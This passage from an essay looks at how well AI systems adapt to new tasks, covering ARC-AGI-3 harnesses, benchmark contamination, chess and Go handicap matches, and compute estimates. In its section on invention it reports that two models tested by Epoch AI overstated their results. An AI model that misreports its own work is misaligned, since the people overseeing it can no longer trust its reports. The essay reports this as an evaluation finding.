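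Many other models still cannot do this. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games. So a model can be good at static puzzles without being good at finding things out for itself.

### What the harness contributes

A *harness* is the software around a model in a test. It determines the model's input, memory and available actions. Because a language model's parameters do not change as it plays, the harness has to supply any information the model needs from earlier moves.

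ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its other type of harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long.

In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could see a list of its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also discarded the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

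The technology site TNW drew a strong conclusion from the September results in an article titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Reducing the effort from maximum to medium cut the score from 62.7% to 38.6% in the standard harness, but the score stayed at about 98% in the adapter. Apparently, the model has much less to work out when it remembers its earlier conclusions.

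But the adapter contains no advice about the games. It only gives the model back its own work, so the ability to discover the rules must come from the model. Other harnesses can contain strategies that people have written, in which case people have done some of the adapting. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that with the "Duke harness", Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but still scored 0% on another game that the harness's designers had not seen.

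TNW is right that the popular comparison of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 99.9% for Astra mixes two harnesses, but the improvement is still very large within each one. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the private ones.

The adapter also makes comparisons with people fairer to the model, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness tests a different skill, writing notes good enough to continue from. A person who lost their memory after each move could still do well by writing down everything important. Astra was evidently not very good at this, and Claude Fable 5.2, which leads in the standard harness, is better. The skill will matter more in jobs that last for months, where no harness can give a model everything it has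 thought.

### Practice on similar games

Developers can also raise a score by having a model practise on imitations of the test. They ask the model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeat. After millions of these puzzles, little in the real test is likely to be new to the model.

The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Models receive the grids as digits, and the foundation did not tell Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think which digit stood for which colour. The model still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. An early version of o3 had an even more direct advantage. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI told the foundation that the model's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1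 dataset.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for, because the private games have little in common with the public ones. But the format is public, and a laboratory could build thousands of its own games on a 64 by 64 grid. A jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is what one would expect from such practice, though a general improvement could also explain it.

The models also got much better at mathematics and office work during these months, which practice on grid games would hardly explain. But developers work on many skills at once, so the skills could have improved separately. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. That is better evidence of adaptation, but the game is a sequel, and the model may have read a great deal about the original.

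The results would still have some value if a model had practised. By Chollet's definition, a system that needs more experience to reach the same skill is less intelligent, though it can do the same things. Many of the human testers had probably played video games before, too. A model that had practised on ten thousand games would still have to work out the rules of the next one. It would be adaptable within one kind of task, much like Kriuk's equation solver, but might be no better than before at learning an unfamiliar job.

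Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a purpose-built system that scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes this result to many separate design and training decisions rather than any single component.

A high score on a new kind of test in its first week would be the best evidence that practice isn't the main reason AI models do well on tests. So far, models have scored low on new kinds of tests at first. In July, GPT-5.6 models scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 92.5% on the second, but only 7.8% on the third, though part of that failure was due to the harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

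### Paid work and easy questions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents (models that work through many steps by themselves) on work instead of games. It uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and an agent's score is the share of projects where its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

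The model that got almost everything right in the games matched a professional on about one freelance project in five. Doing well in the games requires the skill of an ordinary person who has never seen them before, while doing well on the projects requires the skill of someone who does the work for a living. Hardly anyone could match the professionals on 41% of projects across many trades. The index therefore measures breadth of expert skill, and it measures adaptability only indirectly, because a model may have practised many of the skills involved.

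Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Unreliability may be part of the problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from visual mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

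Small error rates add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete a 30-step job without a mistake only 40% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them. Even a model that adapts well to a new job needs to be able to do this before an employer can let it work unsupervised.

The drop from 97% to 86% also matters because a person who can answer a question can usually still answer it when it is reworded. A model that can't has probably learned something narrower than the test was meant to measure.

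### Learning that lasts

In all these tests, a model adapts within one session. Its parameters stay fixed, and what it works out is stored only in the conversation and any notes. ARC Prize uses the term "continual learning" for carrying lessons from one level to the next, but these lessons last only as long as the game, and a new conversation starts without them. A new employee, by contrast, is usually much more useful after six months than on the first day.

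Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini project, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. The Decoder reported his remarks in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

A model could keep learning if the company continued to adjust its parameters after release, but new training can overwrite what a network already knows, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The company would also have to check the changed model again for errors and dangerous behaviour. If millions of people shared one model, the company would have to prevent what the model learned from one customer from reaching another. Test-time training avoids most of these problems because its changes are used only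 for the current test.

Developers mostly give models written records instead. Frieder's agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and code they can reuse. The files remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won ARC Prize's 2026 award for research papers, give a model a complete history of what it has seen and done, and let it search that history with code.

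Such records work well for facts and rules, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle. The model also has to find the right note when it needs it, which gets harder as the files grow. Still, a model with good files could get much better at a job without any change to its parameters, and an employer might not care how it improved.

Models do learn in a lasting way when their developers train a new version. OpenAI released GPT-6 in early September 2026, GPT-6.1 at the end of that month and GPT-6.2 in November. But the developers decide what each version learns, so they do much of the adapting. A system that learned while it worked would have to decide for itself what to keep.

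### Invention

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player only has to discover rules that somebody has already invented. Testing whether a model can invent something new is harder, because a good idea doesn't count as new if the model has already read about it.

Epoch AI tried to get round this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that they had never seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already had information about the method, so their attempts were not a fair test of invention.

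This evidence comes from one problem, and both models that were fairly tested on it are older than GPT-6. The result is also hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, in which general models have settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. Feedback may explain the difference. A program such as Lean can confirm each step of a proof, while a training experiment gives slow, noisy results that a hopeful researcher can misread. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper similarly says that reasoning models succeed only in familiar fields where answers can be checked exactly.

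ARC Prize sees invention as the next gap to measure. According to Faisal, its team thinks the best models can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas as well as known ones.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a little more careful, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the research association AGI Society, points out that neither man defined AGI or named a test for it, and adds that no generally accepted test exists.

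OpenAI has long defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The September results do not show this. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. Astra's score of 21% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it fell well short, at least in freelance work. OpenAI's stronger results in mathematics add little to Brockman's case. AGI Society observes that a different, unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and that the combined abilities of several systems are not evidence about any one of them.

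The ARC Prize Foundation's definition is closer to adaptability, because it requires a system to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. That seems right, since matching people at learning 55 private games is strong evidence of how well Astra learns games, but weaker evidence of how well it would learn to run a shop or calm an angry customer.

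Others define general intelligence less strictly. In February 2026, seven months before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in Nature that language models already had it. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates its arrival earlier. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

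Both arguments are sound if general intelligence means breadth, but weaker if it means adaptability, because language models that answered without reasoning first did badly on ARC-AGI-1, a test most people find easy. As Agüera y Arcas would point out, even those models did things nobody had directly trained them to do, which shows some adaptability, but not as much as a person has.

Yann LeCun, by contrast, said in May that current language models are not intelligent at all. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not as knowledge or practised skill. At the time, the best models still scored below 1% on the games. The scores since September are the strongest evidence against him so far, unless practice on similar games explains them. His definition cannot rule out all relevant training, since people also bring a lifetime of experience to a new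 problem.

Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first remark compares Astra with his own abilities, which is a high standard for generality, since most people could not do everything he can. His second remark is about invention. Epoch AI's results support it somewhat, and the mathematical proofs support it less.

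Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast amounts of computation to answer a simple question. Astra appears to learn the games faster than people do because the score counts only what happens during play. Bach also counts the training, and by that measure people learn from far less data.

He also has a point about computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. A tester's wages would be a fairer comparison, because OpenAI's price has to cover hardware as well, but wages for the ten minutes or so that a game takes would come to only a few dollars.

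## How far specialised systems exceed people

An AI does well on the ARC-AGI-3 games if it learns as efficiently as an ordinary person, but chess programs passed the best people in 1997 and have kept improving since. The *margin* is the distance between a system's level and the best human level on a task. A task's *ceiling* is the best result any system could reach, which limits the margin. To judge whether a general system would be far ahead of people in nearly everything, we therefore need to know how large the margins of specialised systems are and whether other tasks leave room for margins like those in chess.

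### Ratings

Chess players measure their level with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score in a game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁) ÷ 400))

Here *R*₁ is the player's rating and *R*₂ is the opponent's. If the player is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1 ÷ 1.01, about 0.99. A draw counts as half a point, so an expected score of 0.91 over 100 games could come from 91 wins and nine losses or 82 wins and 18 draws, and it does not mean a 91% chance of winning.

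After each game, the system adds *K* × (actual score − expected score) to the player's rating, where *K* is a fixed number. If *K* is 10, a player with an expected score of 0.91 gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat.

Magnus Carlsen led the human chess rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were only 12 points behind, which gave Carlsen an expected score of about 0.52 against either of them.

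Stockfish is probably the strongest chess program, and version 19 has a rating of 3905 on the list that Pohl (2026) maintains. Simply subtracting Carlsen's rating gives a gap of 1,101 points and an expected score of 0.998 for Stockfish. Carlsen would then draw about one game in 280 and lose the rest.

But programs earn their ratings against other programs and people earn theirs against other people, with hardly any serious games to connect the two scales. The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every program on a list would not change any prediction about games between them. Pohl chose 3905 as a fixed reference point and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for such programs no longer exist.

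*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and at 3829 in a related variant. Those ratings would give Carlsen one draw in about 840 games and one in about 180, respectively. He would almost always lose either way, but the ratings vary too much for the exact size of the gap to mean much.

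The best chess programs may also be nearing the limit of how well they can score, at least against each other. Stockfish gained only 94 points on Pohl's list between version 16 in June 2023 and version 19 in September 2026. 63% of his 27,000 test games ended in draws, although he used openings designed to make draws less likely. Most experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. People do make such mistakes, so a program could still score better against them.

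### Playing without a queen

A handicap measures a program's advantage over people in terms of the game itself. If a program gives up a piece at the start and still scores half the points against a person, its advantage in skill is worth about as much as that piece. Measuring this requires games between programs and people, which the rating lists don't include.

Most recent handicap matches involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by AlphaZero's method. The table gives scores in points, and a draw counts as half a point for each side. In blitz, a player has about three minutes for the game plus a second or two per move, and in bullet about one minute.

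| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Fast, mostly blitz | 3 | 7 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Fast, partly blitz | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14 | 2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Blitz | 14 | 20 |
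| A rook | Club players and masters, 2025 (31 games) | Slow | 22 | 9 |

Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also drew a bullet match against Leela playing without its queen. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the handicap programs, writes that Nakamura had expected an extra rook to help him much more than an extra knight.

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so the difference in their results came mostly from the program. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that Navara faced a regular network with a setting that made it avoid draws, while Liang faced one trained specially for handicap games. The regular network would have beaten either man in an ordinary game. But the best move when a knight behind is often different from the best move in an equal position, because the side with fewer pieces benefits from avoiding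 exchanges and keeping the position complicated. Although the program was already far above human level at chess, the developers had to retrain it for a modest change in the starting position.

In 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered a prize for a positive score against Leela, which played without its queen while the opponent played without a knight. Xiong was the only player to win the prize. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several other grandmasters tried without success. Winning a game usually took more than 70 moves, which is a lot to play in three minutes without a serious mistake.

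People do much better against chess programs when they have time to think. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, it still scored 22 out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of about 2321. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the same handicap program had performed at about 2909. Everyone who beat it in the slow games without a rook played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

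From these games, the project estimates that a slow match would be even for a player rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or 2600 with an extra knight. If so, Carlsen would score about 0.76 points per game with an extra knight, by Elo's formula. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) records that Joel Benjamin, who had helped prepare Deep Blue, played eight slow games with an extra knight in January 2025 and led 4 to 3 before the last one. His rating was only 2473, so he was doing better than the estimate predicts.

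These results make the margin look smaller than the ratings do. Stockfish would almost always beat Carlsen from the normal starting position, yet Carlsen would probably be the favourite against Leela in a slow game if he started a knight ahead. Both measures can be right, because superhuman skill consists largely of making fewer and smaller mistakes, and a strong player with enough extra material can make a few and still win.

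General-purpose language models are not close to either. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best one in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, has an estimated human rating of about 2130, based on only 13 games. That is strong club play, and well above the 1200 that Carlsen guessed for o3 in 2025.

### Two stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player receives a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game. In *Code Name*, a Go forum discussion, Jasiek recalls that before AlphaGo some professionals claimed they could always beat God with a handicap of three stones, or perhaps four.

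Go professionals can now test themselves against something closer to perfect play. Lantz's *go lives* describes a program called FineArt that gives professionals two stones, a head start worth about 18 or 19 points of territory, and still wins about 90% of the games. These are casual games with a minute per move, so they may exaggerate the margin, as blitz chess does.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took two extra stones in a match against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He had five hours per game, while KataGo took at most 20 seconds per move, according to Live in the Future. Shin lost the first game but won the second by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to *AI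 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) in the same newspaper.

If the handicap was worth 18.5 points, KataGo made up 14 of them in the second game and seven in the third. These figures are only a rough guide to the margin, because a player who is safely ahead often gives up a few points to avoid risk, and three games are a very small sample. Still, the best professional with plenty of time apparently needs about two stones against KataGo, which is less than the three or four that professionals once thought they would need against a perfect player. KataGo may be some way short of perfect play.

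### What sets the ceiling

Chess and Go can be played far better than people play them because the games are complicated, have fixed rules and involve no luck. Few other tasks have all three features.

Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better than draw against one. Checkers is much harder, but its best players came close to perfect play. "Checkers Is Solved" (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. When the program Chinook played the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994, all six games were drawn before illness forced him to withdraw. A perfect program would have had some advantage over Tinsley in a very long match, but a typical game would still have been drawn.

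Poker leaves more room for skill, but luck makes that skill harder to see. In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against four leading professionals. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), which is a very large margin by professional standards. But if luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of 14 big blinds, then after *n* hands the expected lead is 0.147 × *n* big blinds, while the standard deviation of the total is 14 × √*n*.

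| Hands played | Expected lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.7 | 140 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1,470 | 1,400 | 85% |
| 120,000 | 17,640 | 4,850 | More than 99.9% |

If each row were a single game of chess, the first would be a lead of about 30 Elo points and the second about 300, though the players' skill is the same in both. The apparent margin therefore depends on how much play counts as one task. Superior skill at poker would give a machine little advantage in a single evening, but over millions of hands the machine would almost certainly come out ahead.

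Weather forecasting is limited because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for only two more days, and reducing it to a tenth adds less than a week. The smallest disturbances grow even faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting daily weather at about two weeks, however good the instruments and models are.

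AI models have improved on the older weather programs, which calculate forecasts from the laws of physics. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their model GraphCast was more accurate than the best such program on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. The European weather centre, which runs that program, put its own AI model into regular use in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The margin over people is much larger than these margins over other programs, because nobody can forecast the world's weather ten days ahead unaided. The remaining room for improvement is nonetheless limited.

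Forecasters of world events face both chance and missing information. Researchers measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record) scored 0.081 in October 2025. The best language model at the time, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A forecaster who is always 91% sure, and right 91% of the time, would score almost the same as the superforecasters, and the equivalent figure for GPT-4.5 is about 89%.

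On the institute's trend line, the models would match superforecasters around November 2026. It is less clear how far ahead they could get after that. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses, and nobody knows how much of politics or economics is similarly unpredictable. A score of 0 would require every outcome to be predictable from the information available, which is very unlikely. If the best achievable score were 0.06, for example, no system could beat the superforecasters by more than about 0.02.

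Doctors also work with incomplete information, but they can often get more by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI tested this process in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, a study published in October 2026. Its AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding at each step what to ask or test. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

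The margin was 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. Rare diseases favour a system trained on text about nearly all of them, since a generalist may never have seen a given one. But "superhuman" implies a comparison with the best people available for each case, and these physicians were generalists. A hospital would send many of the hard cases to a specialist, and a team of specialists might have done much better. The patients were also simulated, so they could not look pale or give misleading answers out of embarrassment. The results show a large margin over generalists but not how the system compares with the best human diagnosticians.

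Sorting these domains by ceiling gives a more useful picture than sorting them by how difficult they feel:

| What sets the ceiling | Domain | Margin over the best people |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, close to human play | Noughts and crosses, checkers | None or very small |
| The rules, far above human play | Chess, Go | Nearly every game, or about two stones in Go |
| Luck | Poker | Small per hand, decisive over many thousands |
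| Chaos | Weather | Enormous over unaided people, limited room above current models |
| Chance and missing information | World events | None in October 2025 |
| Missing information, partly obtainable | Diagnosis | Large over generalists, unknown over specialists |

Even where accuracy has a ceiling, a machine can be faster or cheaper than a person. A careful person and a computer will both get a long multiplication right, but the computer can do billions of them in the time the person needs for one. An AI that forecasts only as well as a superforecaster could still answer a million questions a day. Where more answers are useful, this speed can be a large practical advantage even if the machine is no more accurate than people.

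### How long machines took

Yudkowsky has argued that AI might pass quickly from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein, because human brains differ much less from one another than from those of other animals. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* illustrates the idea with a machine that reaches the ordinary level one day and Einstein's the next.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to Kasparov's level, and that backgammon programs took about two decades. The clearest cases of faster progress were in easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and simple board games.

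Go programs also took about two decades to cross most of the range of human skill. In 1997, the best one won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. Programs crossed the last part of the range much faster. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, less than a year after a program first beat a professional without a handicap.

The large gap between beginners and champions is puzzling if brains are so alike. Grace suggests that harmful mutations keep people's abilities spread out, just as removing a random part usually makes a machine worse. Slate Star Codex adds that brains did not evolve for chess, so most people use only a small part of their brain's power when they play. A reader's comment on Grace's article offers a simpler explanation, that champions have practised far more than beginners. Practice probably explains much of the range in chess, because even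 very talented people play badly on their first day. If so, the four decades are the time programs took to match talent and years of practice combined, which does not directly affect Yudkowsky's argument about similar brains.

The decades also include the time the field needed to invent methods and build faster computers. Once a good method existed, AlphaZero went from making random moves to playing far better than the best people within one nine-hour training run.

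Recent general models have improved faster than the early game programs did. On ARC-AGI-3, AI went from almost zero to outperforming the typical tester within six months, though part of the gain came from a better harness. In mathematics, AI fell one point short of an olympiad gold medal in 2024 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. AI's slow progress through the range of human skill in board games is therefore weak evidence that it will take decades to cross that range in other domains. It does show that AI can reach an average person's level long before it reaches an expert's.

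### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

A program can beat the best people by a large margin and still play badly in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, even though amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

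The attack relies on a rare shape. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. A human player of moderate strength would see the danger by counting the empty points left next to the ring.

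People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method from the attacking program's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. Three years later, Shin, a far better player, needed two extra stones to win with conventional play.

An amateur beats the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle, because no three numbers can put each winner above the loser. A rating predicts results well only against opponents who play roughly like those it was based on, which is another reason not to take the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen too literally.

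KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training data. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the third used a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against attacks used in training. But when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers again won most of their games, some with variations on the same ring.

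The weakness is surprising because Go is a single domain with simple rules, and KataGo had played an enormous number of games. But it had played them against itself, and neither side had a reason to build such rings. Its practice therefore covered good play thoroughly but included hardly any examples of some kinds of bad play. KataGo was very strong, but even within Go its skill was narrower than its rating suggested.

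KataGo also could not adapt, because its parameters stay fixed while it plays. It can keep losing to the same trick until people notice and retrain it. A person who lost a large group this way would be suspicious of the next ring, and would probably work out what was wrong after two or three losses. Magicians and confidence tricksters exploit similar flaws in people, but people can usually learn from a few bad experiences. Great skill at a task does not make up for an inability to adapt when an opponent is looking for the cases that training missed.

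## What more computation gives an adaptable system

Chess and Go programs use computation to play at a superhuman level, but each can do this in only one game. A system that adapted as well as people do could use the same computation on almost any task. How much it would gain depends on how its owners use the computation, and they have four main options.

With more computation, developers can train a larger model or train it for longer. They can also let the trained model use more computation on each problem, which for a language model means writing more tokens before it answers. They can run the model on faster chips, or spread it over more chips, so that it does the same work in less time. They can also run many copies at once.

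A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and writing a token takes about two per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. With the same number of operations, the finished model could write 900 billion tokens, which its owner could divide among a few long trains of thought or many short ones. Running a model faster doesn't increase the number of operations in a task, but it requires hardware that can do more of them per second.

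### Speed, numbers and quality

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence thinks faster than people. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing thinking system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

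| Use of computation | What improves | Bostrom's form |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or longer-trained model | What the model knows and how well it learns | Quality |
| Longer thinking | The answer to one problem, after a longer wait | Partly quality |
| Faster running | The time each answer takes | Speed |
| More copies | The amount of work done at once | Collective |

Faster thinking and better thinking affect adaptability differently. Suppose a salesperson needs to serve 1,000 customers to become good at the job. A machine that thinks like this person but 20 times as fast still has to serve about 1,000, while a smarter one might need only 50. The fast machine can make up some of the difference by thinking more about each customer, but it can't learn what no customer has yet revealed. By Chollet's definition, a machine is more intelligent only if it learns more from the same experience.

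Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains that the three have different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach". A fast mind, for example, could put the equivalent of centuries of human work into designing a smarter one. This assumes that an ordinary mind could design a smarter one given enough time.

### Brains and chips

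In *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo points out that transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons. A mind that ran four million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in about eight seconds.

No AI thinks as fast as its chip sends a single signal, because each thought takes an enormous number of signals. A brain's connections all work at the same time, but a chip has far fewer arithmetic circuits than a brain has connections, so it has to compute a large network one part at a time. Total operations per second is therefore a better basis for comparing them than the speed of one signal.

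Nobody knows how much computation it would take to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, starts from roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying a signal once every one to ten seconds, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20, though Carlsmith puts less weight on that method. He concludes that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be necessary.

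Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI systems use. Newer chips are faster, and large data centres have 100,000 chips or more.

| If a brain needs | Brains per H100 | Brains per 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 operations a second | 100 | 10 million |
| 10^15 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10^17 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 10^21 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

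The same data centre could therefore have the computing power of ten million people or of a tenth of one person. These figures also leave out memory and how fast chips can move data, which often limit AI systems more than arithmetic does.

Carlsmith compares estimating the computation needed to match the human brain to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing bridge. The existing bridge shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Having enough bricks also doesn't mean that anyone knows how to build the bridge. If 10^15 operations a second is enough to match the brain, a single chip has been powerful enough for years, and the right program has been missing.

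### Returns in board games

Board games allow clean measurements of how skill grows with computation. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 players using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and varied the size of the network and the length of training. Saved versions of these players then played about 700 million games against one another.

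On every board, the best players played little better than random until they had some minimum amount of training. After that, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until the players reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games.

A simple game has the same property. If each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. Jones suggests that training may work like collecting strategies, where more computation gives a better chance of having the best one, but adds that the similarity could be a coincidence.

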